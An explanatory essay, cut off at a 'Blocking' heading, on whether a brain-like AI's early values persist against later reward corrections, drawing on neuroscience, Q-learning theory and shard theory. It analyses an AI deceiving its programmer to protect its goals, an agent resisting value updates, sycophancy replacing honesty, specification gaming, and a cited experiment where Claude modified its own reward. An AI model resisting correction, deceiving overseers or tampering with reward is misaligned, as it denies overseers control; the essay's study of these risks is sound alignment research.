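# Whether a brain-like AI's early values stay stable or resist later correction

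## Innate drives, learned values and the point in dispute

Brain-like AI is a hypothetical form of AI that would learn and plan on the same principles as the human brain. Researchers usually model it on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number called a reward that rates the results, and adjusts itself accordingly. A brain-like AI would add a world-model (a learned picture of how things are and how actions would change them) and a learned critic, which scores plans as good or bad before the system carries them out. It would also keep learning for as long as it ran.

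A brain-like AI would begin with no likes or dislikes about honesty, money or people, because it would have no concept of them. Its designers would write a few built-in drives, the counterparts of pain and hunger, and its other motivations would form through experience. Some researchers expect the drives to keep reshaping the system's values throughout its life, while others expect values that form early to resist later correction. The disagreement matters to designers because they will probably get some of the drives wrong.

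### How it differs from a language model

Today's chatbots work differently. Their developers first train a large language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and the model picks up human ways of reasoning along with human vocabulary. They then train it further with reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now an AI safety researcher at Astera, is one of the few people who connect theories of the brain with the safety of future AI. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), part of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he attributes the abilities of language models overwhelmingly to imitation. He also argues that they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way because they started from human examples.

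A brain-like AI would lack a language model's human starting point and would also be structured differently. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post in the series *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, points out that a language model has no separate critic, so no single component determines its goals. The same post warns that the human starting point may matter less the longer developers train a model by reinforcement, which would make the two kinds of system more alike.

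Whether later rewards can change a system's values is an open question only while the system can still learn. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe the usual practice with deployed reinforcement learning systems as "train-then-fix", meaning that the system learns nothing after deployment until its performance drops and somebody retrains it. They think this is a mistake. Animals keep learning throughout their lives, and Pisupati and Niv (2022), in *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, treat this as a remarkable ability that artificial systems have yet to match.

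### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he proposes that more than 90 per cent of it by volume, including the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, starts out producing useless output and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. Genes fix its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and each region's learning rate, which can change as the animal grows up, but they don't supply its content. On this account, a newborn's cortex resembles a neural network with random weights, or a memory with nothing in it yet.

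The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and runs fixed circuits for things like vomiting and goosebumps. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird, and connects directly to another circuit for running away. Its other job, which Byrnes sets out in *Two subsystems* (2026), is to send training signals to the learning part. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, he suggests, and learn such different things largely because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a person's rewards social standing. (He admits that this is an oversimplification.)

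An innate drive here means a built-in rule that marks some situation or thought as good or bad. Together, the drives make up the reward function, which produces the reward signal that the rest of the system learns from.

The steering part has no direct access to ordinary concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. These exist only as patterns in the learning part, and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. A programmer faces the same obstacle. If the AI has formed a concept of honesty at all, it will be somewhere in a huge learned world-model, unlabelled, so the programmer cannot simply write code that refers to it.

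The designers of a brain-like AI would set its innate drives, as evolution did for animals. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. A company could, for example, write in a drive to increase its own bank balance. Byrnes thinks the AI may need a curiosity drive, at least early in training, to become capable of much. It would lack compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness unless somebody worked out how the human versions function and persuaded developers to copy them.

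This theory is Byrnes's synthesis, and other scientists reject parts of it. For evidence from newborns, he cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Most of his confidence, though, comes from how many facts of neuroscience and psychology he has explained by assuming that the theory is true. That is a good reason for him to believe it, but a weaker one for anyone else. He counts as likely opponents the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules for particular mental tasks, and anyone who compares the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never considered the question in these terms.

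A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". A 2023 study of the mouse brain does give the theory some support. It found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly as one would expect if evolution had put most of its specific instructions there, though other explanations are surely possible.

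Christian, Nasvytis and colleagues raise a doubt that bears more directly on values. They write that reinforcement learning is a powerful model of how animals learn in brief, controlled experiments, but does not readily explain how behaviour develops over a whole life. Their model combines a learner that works within one lifetime with another that works across lifetimes.

The dispute over values could remain even if much of this criticism is correct. It requires only a source of reward that learning does not change and a learned critic that trains on that reward, and engineers could build both whether or not the human cortex starts out empty. But if the criticism is correct, human lives would be weaker evidence about the machine.

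### From a taste of cake to a plan

When a four-year-old tastes cake for the first time, signals from her tongue travel to her cortex and her brainstem. In the cortex, they join what she already knows about cake, such as how it looks, what people call it and that it sometimes comes with candles. In the brainstem, they reach fixed circuits that respond to sweet, energy-rich food by emitting a reward.

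Her learned critic (also called the value function) had predicted little reward as the fork approached. The actual reward is much larger, and the mismatch triggers a value update, which changes the value function so that similar thoughts score higher in future. The update roughly credits whatever she is thinking about at that moment. She is thinking about cake, so the concept "cake" now has positive value.

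Three weeks later she passes a bakery and thinks of asking for a cake on her birthday. Because the thought contains the concept of cake, the value function gives it a high score, and it persists where a less appealing thought would have faded. She starts to consider which parent to ask. She has tasted no sugar this time, and her brainstem contains nothing about bakeries or birthdays. She is motivated by a learned value, which is a liking she has acquired for something she has a concept of.

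Credit can also go to the wrong person or thing. Byrnes imagines that Tessa punches somebody in the stomach, and that the victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa from then on. The victim's innate drive against pain worked as it should, but the learned value attached to the wrong person.

### Two functions that can disagree

The reward function responds to what happens to the agent and, in some designs, to what the agent is thinking. The value function scores thoughts about what the agent might do, based on that agent's own past. Each score is an estimate of the reward a plan would bring, so it can be wrong.

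Byrnes illustrates the gap in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* by asking whether a woman named Carol will take cocaine. He argues that this depends on whether the thought appeals to her when it comes to mind, not on whether cocaine would in fact give her a large reward or whether she believes it would. A person who has only read about the drug may be sure that it feels intensely good and still have no desire for it, because reading does little to train the value function. A reinforcement learner therefore wants whatever its reward-trained value function scores highly, which may not be reward itself.

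The same experience can also teach different values. Suppose designers punish an AI with negative reward whenever they catch it lying. Either a dislike of lying or a dislike of getting caught would fit that history. The two lead to different choices only when the AI finds that it can lie undetected, and the value function must then score a kind of plan for which it has no past rewards.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* works through one such case in a thought experiment about a chatbot with a separate critic and human raters who supply the reward. Early in training, the critic might learn to favour honest answers, since raters mark down statements that they can see are false. But sometimes the raters miss a false statement, so the reward is higher than the critic predicted and its preference for honesty weakens a little. The preference also weakens when a mistaken rater marks down a true statement.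 A rival rule, "say what the user believes", predicts the raters' behaviour better than honesty does and is hardly more complicated, so over time it outcompetes honesty. The post presents this as a simplified sketch and cautions readers not to rely on it too heavily. It does show that a designer will not always want value updates to continue, since here faulty rewards eroded a good early value.

### What "stable" can mean

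The dispute is over whether a reward signal that contradicts an agent's early values still changes them after they have formed. An agent is in lock-in if a learned value no longer changes even though the reward signals would favour a different one.

People can mean different things when they call a value stable. For example, a girl tries an olive at six, finds it revolting and concludes that she hates olives. By thirty her palate has changed, and she would enjoy them.

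- She may never eat another olive. Her dislike lasts because nothing *challenges* it, and a single good olive might be enough to end it.
- She may eat olives at a dozen dinners, get a pleasant taste each time, and go on disliking them. Here the contrary reward arrives and the value *survives* it.
- She may tell her hosts that she has an allergy. Now she is *preventing* the challenge, and her dislike lasts because she acts to protect it.

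A survey showing that adults keep their childhood tastes does not show which of these cases applies, and a laboratory test of whether old values yield to new rewards covers only the middle one. The last case is more reasonable than the olive example suggests. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considers an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to change its goals. If the programmer succeeds, the AI will no longer work on cancer, and a cure becomes less likely. By the AI's present values, that outcome is bad and tricking the programmer is a good plan. This is goal preservation. An AI needs only a goal about the future and enough foresight to see what threatens it, and need not dislike change itself.

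There are three main views. The first is that innate drives keep reshaping values for life. Byrnes defends this view for humans, calling it "RL with continuous learning" (RL is reinforcement learning), but grants exceptions such as childhood phobias and regional accents. The second is that early values become entrenched, because they govern what the agent does and therefore what it later learns, and because a capable agent will defend them. The third is that the outcome depends on which value updates the design allows. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) offers a basis for this view by describing how reward sculpts an agent's motives and can sculpt them too closely, and *What Values May an AI Learn?* mentions the option of halting the critic's training once it has learned good values. These views overlap. Byrnes, for example, expects lifelong reshaping in people but warns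 that an AI could acquire a motive to stop such reshaping.

### Why designers expect to get drives wrong

This would matter less if designers could write the right reward function at the first attempt. Byrnes thinks that nobody knows how to turn a book on ethical conduct into code that emits a correct reward, and that researchers therefore settle for things they can measure. His example is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two copies of an AI argue opposite sides of a question. Its inventors would presumably rather reward the right answer, but they can't write that reward when they don't know the answer, so the proposal uses "+1 for winning", which is easy to write.

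Substitutes like this can lead to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. For example, programmers wanted a program to finish the course in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, but it scored many points by going in circles instead.

Few people are working on the problem. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) says that researchers who combine neuroscience with AI work mostly on learning algorithms and hardly at all on the reward function. Copying human drives would not solve the problem. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers ways this could fail. For example, an AI with something like human social instincts might end up caring about the wrong set of beings. An AI might also stop being honest once it is far stronger than people, if its honesty depended on a balance of power.

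When an AI steering a boat in a video game goes round in circles, its programmers switch it off, edit the reward function and train it again. A brain-like AI with years of experience would already have values when its programmers corrected its reward function, and retraining it from scratch would erase everything else it had learned.

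## The view that innate drives keep reshaping values for life

If innate drives reshape values for as long as an agent learns, programmers who found a mistake in a brain-like AI's reward function might not need to start again. They could correct the code and leave the AI running, and its values would gradually adjust to the new reward function. Nobody can test this on a brain-like AI yet, so the case for it comes from observations of people, the mathematics of reinforcement learning and experiments on animals.

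### Two stories about growing up

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes contrasts two accounts of how a child's values develop. Under "RL with continuous learning", a girl who spends her days with her parents learns the ways of thinking and acting that her innate drives reward around them. She learns different ways with her friends and as an adult, because her drives reward different things in each setting. Under "RL learn-then-get-stuck", she learns her ways in childhood and keeps them whatever happens afterwards.

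Byrnes thinks the continuous story, in which innate drives keep reshaping values for life, is mostly right for humans and probably for other animals. He relies partly on twin and adoption studies, which suggest that the effects of parenting style fade once children grow up, and partly on changes in culture. Most Americans once opposed gay marriage, for example, and most now accept it. In *Heritability: Five Battles*, he adds that most American women gave up breastfeeding within a generation in the mid-twentieth century, although their ancestors had done so since the age of the dinosaurs.

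The cultural examples vary in strength. Most of the women who bottle-fed their babies were a generation younger than those who had breastfed, so the custom could have changed without anyone changing a settled value. Mobile phones, another of his examples, hardly required a new value, since the people who bought them already wanted to talk to their friends. Gay marriage is better evidence because opinion moved faster than one generation replaces another, so many people must have changed their minds. Some of them, though, may have changed their beliefs about gay people rather than their values.

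Byrnes attributes all this to the amount of "shaking the jar" in a long life. People move house, change jobs, fall in love and meet others who live differently. Along the way they try many patterns of thought and behaviour, at least briefly, and keep the ones that their own drives reward. Some of these patterns were hidden from them or seemed unappealing when they were children. One reader of the post doubted that a lifetime is long enough for this, because a person who starts in one region of possible experience may never reach the others.

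Byrnes argues that even during childhood, parents control the reward far less than they appear to. Suppose a boy enjoys defiant thoughts and has, say, 3,000 of them a day. Each one immediately brings an innate reward, and his parents cannot see his thoughts. They praise him only a few times a day, sometimes when he has misbehaved without their noticing, and he may not like the praise.

The designers of a brain-like AI would have more influence over it than parents have over a child, because they would write the reward function itself and could in principle make it respond to what the AI is thinking. So even if parental influence fades, that is no reason to expect the designers' influence to fade too.

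Byrnes grants that childhood phobias can last into adulthood, that regional accents usually do, and that many people never change their default religious affiliation or party loyalty. An accent is more a habit of speech than a value, and people loyal to the same party can disagree on many issues. Phobias are a bigger problem for his view, because a person can encounter many harmless spiders and stay afraid.

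*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers an explanation for why a fear of harmless spiders can persist. A learned predictor in the brain anticipates bodily reactions such as a racing heart, and it can also trigger them. If the idea of a spider sets off the reaction, the prediction comes true and the predictor has no error to learn from. Nothing else in the brain independently signals that garden spiders are harmless. The fear may therefore survive thousands of encounters, and a therapist may have to design the exposures carefully to shift it. Lifelong reshaping thus needs a reward signal that the agent's own learned reactions cannot produce.

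### The arithmetic of a value update

Byrnes distinguishes value updates, like the one after the first taste of cake, from learning facts. A woman who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates her world-model but still wants the same things. If she becomes depressed and things she used to enjoy become unpleasant, value updates may make her stop wanting them.

He takes value updates to work by temporal-difference learning or something close to it. In its simplest form, the rule is one line:

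V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

- V is the present value of a situation or thought, meaning the agent's estimate of the reward to come. The arrow means "replace the old V with the result on the right".
- r is the reward that has just arrived.
- V′ is the value of whatever comes next.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- α (alpha), the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the value.

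The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the agent expected. When it is zero, the value does not change.

Suppose a badly written drive has trained an AI to flatter people, and flattery now has a value of +10. The programmers correct the drive so that flattery brings a reward of −2. For simplicity, assume that nothing follows the reward, so V′ is 0, and that the learning rate is 0.1.

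The first time the AI flatters somebody after the correction, it expects 10 and gets −2, an error of −12. The value moves by a tenth of that, to 8.8. The next error is −10.8, which takes the value to 7.72. Each experience shrinks the gap between the value and the true reward by a tenth, so after n experiences the value is −2 + 12 × 0.9ⁿ. It is just above zero after the 17th experience and about −0.2 after the 18th.

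Values attached to earlier steps take longer to change. For example, an AI might always ask people about their work before flattering them. Asking brings no reward itself, but with γ at 0.9 it has acquired a value of +9 because it leads to flattery, which is worth +10. After the correction, the value of asking can fall only as the value of flattery falls. If the AI takes both steps each time, the value of asking turns negative on the 32nd occasion.

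The original value of +10 slows the correction but doesn't stop it. If the experiences continue and the learning rate stays at 0.1, any positive starting value will eventually turn negative. A value of +1,000 would do so on the 60th experience. Byrnes describes this pull towards the reward function with a metaphor: "The river wants to flow into the sea." He means it as a warning, because the same pull would lead an AI with faulty drives towards specification gaming.

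### What the convergence theorem proves

The flattery example has one value and one fixed reward. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves a much more general result for an agent that moves between many situations, receives rewards that vary by chance and has to discover which actions are best. A Q-learner stores a value, called Q, for each action in each situation. After taking an action, it moves that action's Q towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q available in the next situation.

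The theorem states that these values converge, with probability 1, to the correct ones, meaning the rewards that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The initial values can be anything, and in the limit they leave no trace. The proof requires the following:

- The world has a finite number of situations and actions, and the chances of each reward and each next situation depend only on the current situation and action. Rewards stay within fixed limits.
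- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- For each action in each situation, the learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The values sit in a look-up table with a separate entry for each pair, so that changing one leaves the others alone.

The condition on learning rates is easier to see in numbers. The rates have to fall, or chance variation in the rewards would keep jolting the values for ever. But if they fall too quickly, the agent stops learning before it has corrected its first impressions. Here is the flattery example again, with a starting value of +10 and a reward of −2 every time:

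| Learning rates | Value turns negative on | Value in the end | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 every time | 18th experience | −2 | No, the squares add up to infinity (harmless here because the reward never varies) |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 … | 6th experience | −2 | Yes |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 … | never | +4 | No, the rates add up to a finite number |

With the learning rates in the bottom row, the AI keeps learning forever and gets a bad result every time, yet it always likes flattery, and half of the original gap never closes. The learning rates alone cause this lock-in, without the AI resisting correction.

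Watkins and Dayan prove the theorem with an imaginary deck of cards. Each card records one experience, with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the agent's initial values. To work out the value of an action, the player goes down from the top until a card matches the situation and action, then flips a coin whose probability of heads equals the learning rate at the time of that experience. On heads, the player replays the experience and continues from the situation it led to, using only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. The agent's current values equal the best scores a player can expect in this game. As the deck grows, the player becomes less and less likely to reach the bottom card within any given number of moves, and because of discounting, whatever happens after many moves adds almost nothing to the score.

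This result supports lifelong reshaping more strongly than it may seem to, because the theorem holds for any initial values. When programmers correct a reward function, the values the AI has acquired by then count as its initial values, and the theorem applies from that point. A Q-learner can stay locked into its earlier values only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails.

But the guarantee requires endless trials of every action, which Watkins and Dayan acknowledge may seem a strong condition. They reply that no method could guarantee the best policy with less when outcomes depend partly on chance, but no real agent tries everything even once. A brain-like AI would also store its values in something like a neural network, where changing one value disturbs others. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge without a look-up table.

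The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. With learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a value is the average of the starting value and every reward so far. If an AI had received +10 for flattery a thousand times, it would need more than 5,000 rewards of −2 before the value it placed on flattery turned negative, and its designers might not have that long.

### Drives that act at the moment of choice

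A drive can also change what an animal does without any relearning. Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, using 12 rats and water that was 9 per cent salt, roughly three times as salty as the sea. Rats will not usually drink water that salty, so the experimenters delivered it through a tube into the mouth.

Just before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

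After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, which these rats had never had before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more interested in levers in general.

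None of the rats had yet tasted salt while short of it, so they had no good experience of it to learn from. When the experimenters later gave them the 9 per cent salt solution, they licked and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for pleasant tastes, about 40 times as much as before. Several days later, once their salt levels had recovered, the lever became partly repellent again, although they had not tasted the solution since the test. Twelve rats is a small group, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with sugar may have helped the rats find a lever attractive.

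Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a way to calculate such a reversal. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa), which reflects the body's current state, to the cue's learned value. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If a need raises κ to 20, for example, the natural logarithm is about 3, and a learned value of −2 becomes an attraction of about +1.

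Robinson and Berridge present their result as evidence against theories, including temporal-difference models, in which a cue's attraction depends only on past rewards. The experiment supports the idea that drives continue to influence learned values, but it is also evidence that the update rule does not fully explain how.

This power seems limited. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes compares the salt study with experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever, so the rats had to learn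 from experience that sugar water was especially good for thirst.

Byrnes suspects that timing explains most of the difference. The salt arrived eight seconds after its lever appeared, just as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. Balleine found that a change in hunger immediately affected how readily rats opened the flap, the last step before food, but not how often they pressed the lever. In Byrnes's theory, the steering part of the brain receives only short-range predictions from the learning part, such as "salt is coming", and not plans with several steps. When the body's needs change, the steering part can respond differently to those predictions.

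Engineers could copy this arrangement. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a standard reinforcement learner with an added drive that tracks how far the body is from its proper balance. A comparable drive in a brain-like AI could change its choices as soon as the designers switched it on. But the old learned value would remain and might affect choices again when the drive subsided, much as the rats' aversion returned. Such a drive also could not easily change a plan to deceive somebody next month, so the designers would have to rely on slow value updates for that.

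### Morality from culture and argument

Many human values seem too abstract for this view to explain. A reader commenting on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that much of morality comes from culture, which people absorb by learning to predict the world. Innate social drives helped create that culture, but so did practical rules that allow even selfish people to cooperate. People then reason about what they have absorbed and extend it, and with enough exposure they come to feel the conclusions.

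The commenter's main example is utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should bring about the greatest total well-being. Hardly anybody had utilitarian intuitions before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel them strongly. Similarly, for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day and had no moral objection to slavery. Human drives cannot have changed much in the past 300 years, so something else must have changed people's values.

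Beren Millidge makes a fuller case in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), though he warns that much of it is speculative and probably wrong in places. He argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn much as they learn other words and ideas. In his account, basic rewards help connect these concepts to behaviour but do not supply their content. In a comment elsewhere, he describes values as the product of a long social process, shaped both by innate drives and by what large groups need to hold together.

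Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to. They prefer to copy people they admire. Young children tend to admire their parents and slightly older children. In adolescence they often turn against their parents and look to their friends. If a boy admires an older girl who loves jazz, he starts to like jazz too and may come to think it is objectively good. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* likewise counts social bonding and mimicry among human instincts, which would make copying other people rewarding in itself.

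He gives a similar answer about moral arguments. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, draws mostly on compassion. Other movements draw on spite, curiosity or a sense of justice. No movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no human drive would reward anyone for caring about that.

The reply convincingly explains why people adopt a cultural value, but the dispute is about whether drives can later remove it. Suppose a student gives up meat because she admires a vegetarian friend, then loses touch with him over the next ten years. If drives keep reshaping her values, her vegetarianism should weaken unless something else rewards it, such as compassion for animals or pride in her consistency. If it lasted without any reward, even after she had tasted meat again and enjoyed it, the value would have outlived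 the drive that produced it. Evidence on such cases is scarce. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, observes that research on values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

Byrnes also concedes that innate drives may not determine which values a person ends up with. Compassion and xenophobia are both part of human nature, and the balance between them varies with personality and perhaps with circumstance. This is consistent with the commenter's historical point that the same drives were compatible with both slavery and its abolition. It also limits how much control designers could gain from lifelong reshaping, because a corrected reward function might rule out some values without determining which of the others an AI acquires.

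The argument about culture could turn out quite differently for a brain-like AI than for people. Byrnes agrees that language models absorb culture through prediction. A brain-like AI could also learn from books that people prize honesty. But on his theory, it would learn this as a fact, like the capital of Uganda, and would have no reason to share that value unless some drive rewarded it for caring what people think.

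Another commenter on the same post proposed treating the reward function as a starting point and raising an AI as people raise children, by talking to it and teaching it. Byrnes accepts that designers would have to plan an AI's training environment together with its drives. But he thinks no upbringing could make up for a sufficiently bad reward function, partly because the AI would eventually enter a world its designers do not control and keep learning there.

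## The view that early values take hold and defend themselves

If early values become entrenched, as the second view holds, a correction to the reward function might come too late to change them. The idea that a motive can outlast its original cause is much older than AI.

### Motives that outlive their origins

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but come to run without them, much as a tree no longer feeds on the seed it grew from. He called this functional autonomy. He was rejecting the view of many early twentieth-century psychologists, who traced every adult motive to a short list of inborn ones. William McDougall, for example, thought that a collector of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist and a mother all drew their energy from the same parental instinct.

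Most of his examples come from ordinary life. A young man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. A workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, although careful work earns him nothing extra and may cost him money. A woman who never wanted her baby looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law. Through years of care she comes to love the child, and she sticks by him even when he turns out to be a criminal who drains her savings.

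The banker no longer goes to sea, so, like the girl who never eats another olive, he gets no rewards, good or bad, that could correct his longing. The workman is better evidence because he does jobs every day and loses money by doing them well. But he may enjoy the work itself or the respect of other craftsmen, and the mother may have an innate attachment that took time to appear. Allport shows that the original reward has gone, but he doesn't rule out that another drive has replaced it. If one has, lifelong reshaping explains the case just as well.

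With animals, experimenters can control the rewards. Allport describes a study in which W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. Olson repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. In another study, rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after learning a short one. Slow value updates would also produce both results, since the habits may have been fading. Allport acknowledges that Olson's experiment does not show whether the scratching was permanent.

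McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the theory in 1920. If a means to an end can turn into a motive, he asked, why don't habits become more compelling as people perfect them? Adults walk, talk and dress with great skill, but mostly to get something else. Allport took the objection seriously and changed the theory. He replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still developing it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking and a learner is eager to drive, but once the skill is automatic, it becomes only a means to other ends. People never finish with science, art or love, so these can keep motivating them for life.

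The reply explains why some interests last longer than others, but it also weakens the case that early values sustain themselves. If unfinished work creates a tension that people want to resolve, that tension looks like an innate drive, and resolving it still rewards the scientist at seventy. A brain-like AI with a curiosity drive might show the same devotion to science and then lose it after its designers switched the drive off.

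### Shard theory

Allport said little about how learning could make a motive independent. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a mechanism they called shard theory. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, introduces it as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile brings a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time a friendship shard forms, which is a learned value together with the situations that activate it.

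In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued against the common assumption that a reinforcement learner wants reward. Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever thinking produced the action. The robot was thinking about rubbish, so it becomes more inclined to notice rubbish and throw it away.

Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. That is a bad plan by the robot's present values. Turner says people avoid addictive pleasures for similar reasons.

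This agrees with Byrnes's point about Carol and cocaine, but it doesn't show that early values last. If reward shaped the robot once, a different reward could reshape it later. Shard theory needs further reasons to expect early values to persist, and Turner's essays give two.

On this view, one reason early values take hold is that they affect which experiences the agent has. A robot that likes tidying rubbish spends its days near rubbish, where it earns more reward for tidying. The other reason is that learning builds most easily on concepts already in use. Turner imagines someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. The simplest lesson is to run from large furry animals, which extends the old fear. Someone with a different first fear might have learned a different lesson.

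Turner also rejects the use of convergence theorems like the one for Q-learning. He argues that if these theorems described real agents, and a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, everyone would eventually travel there to take it. An AI that tried everything, as the theorems require, would soon destroy itself. His objection is sound, but it shows only that later correction isn't guaranteed. Whether early values stay stable still depends largely on whether the agent happens to have the experiences that would correct them.

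The theory fits brain-like AI imperfectly because Turner's essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act and do not plan with a world-model as a brain-like AI would. Turner expects similar conclusions for many planning systems, but thinks the answer probably depends on how much of the computation is a search through options at the moment of choice. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to his essay, reports the writer gwern's opposing view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward.

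The theory also has critics as an account of people. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that it resembles conditioning, the learning by association that psychologists study in animals, but leaves out top-down influences in the brain that may make value-learning less local. Others object that it understates genetic influence on personality. Under the theory, shards need not be permanent. According to *Broad picture of human values*, a liking for lollipops can fade if concerns about health and dentists override it often enough.

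In 2022 Turner argued that a new agent would have no concept of reward, so it would develop other values first, and these would already control its behavior by the time it learned what reward was. In a later essay he withdraws this argument for language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement training begins. He now thinks it more likely that a trained system will pursue reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement training will not spontaneously produce such a system.

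He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its language model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This result supports his claim about such models' goals, but it is little evidence of how long any value lasts. His withdrawn argument may still apply to a brain-like AI, which would start with no concepts. He observes that people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

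### The diamond story

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) follows one early value from its formation until the agent protects it. The aim is an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, which Turner chose because they are simpler than human values. He warns that he made up many of the details and that some will surely be wrong.

1. The AI first learns to predict a large body of data and to imitate people. This gives it a concept of diamonds before it has any strong interest in them.
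2. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. It doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it cannot fake its reactions. The concept that best separates the good cases from the bad ones is "diamond", and a diamond shard forms.
3. The trainers set harder tasks, from mazes to games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each. The AI acquires other values along the way, such as a weak liking for human approval, but the diamond shard contributes to success every time and grows strongest.
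4. The AI goes on to develop more advanced concepts. They gain little influence over its choices, because the concept of a diamond already brings in the reward. Turner says that this gives the old concept "job security".
5. Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to see that further updates might make it care less about diamonds. It then tries to prevent them.

The second step may be the weakest. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* argues that, without great care, the AI would come to value several things related to diamonds, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style or being near diamonds, rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner replies that such values might form alongside the intended one, but he agrees that getting the diamond shard to form properly is hard and calls this a main way his story could fail. He thinks fairly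 simple interventions could plausibly solve this problem.

This objection makes matters worse for designers who fear an early mistake. Steps 3 to 5 could help a liking for glitter last, just as they could a liking for diamonds. If near misses are common and early values last, the AI will often end up with lasting values that nobody intended.

Turner leaves other questions open, including how the diamond shard would keep competing shards from removing it. He also asks what happens when the AI's picture of itself changes. The AI might at first think it is a robot with a body, then discover that it is a program running across a warehouse of computers. Even if no reward had weakened its desire to be near diamonds, it is unclear what that desire would mean after the discovery.

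He thinks researchers could study the early steps in today's networks, using methods that reveal which concepts a network is using. Studying the later steps would probably require a better theory of how values form. But step 4 closely resembles something psychologists have studied in animals for decades.

### Blocking

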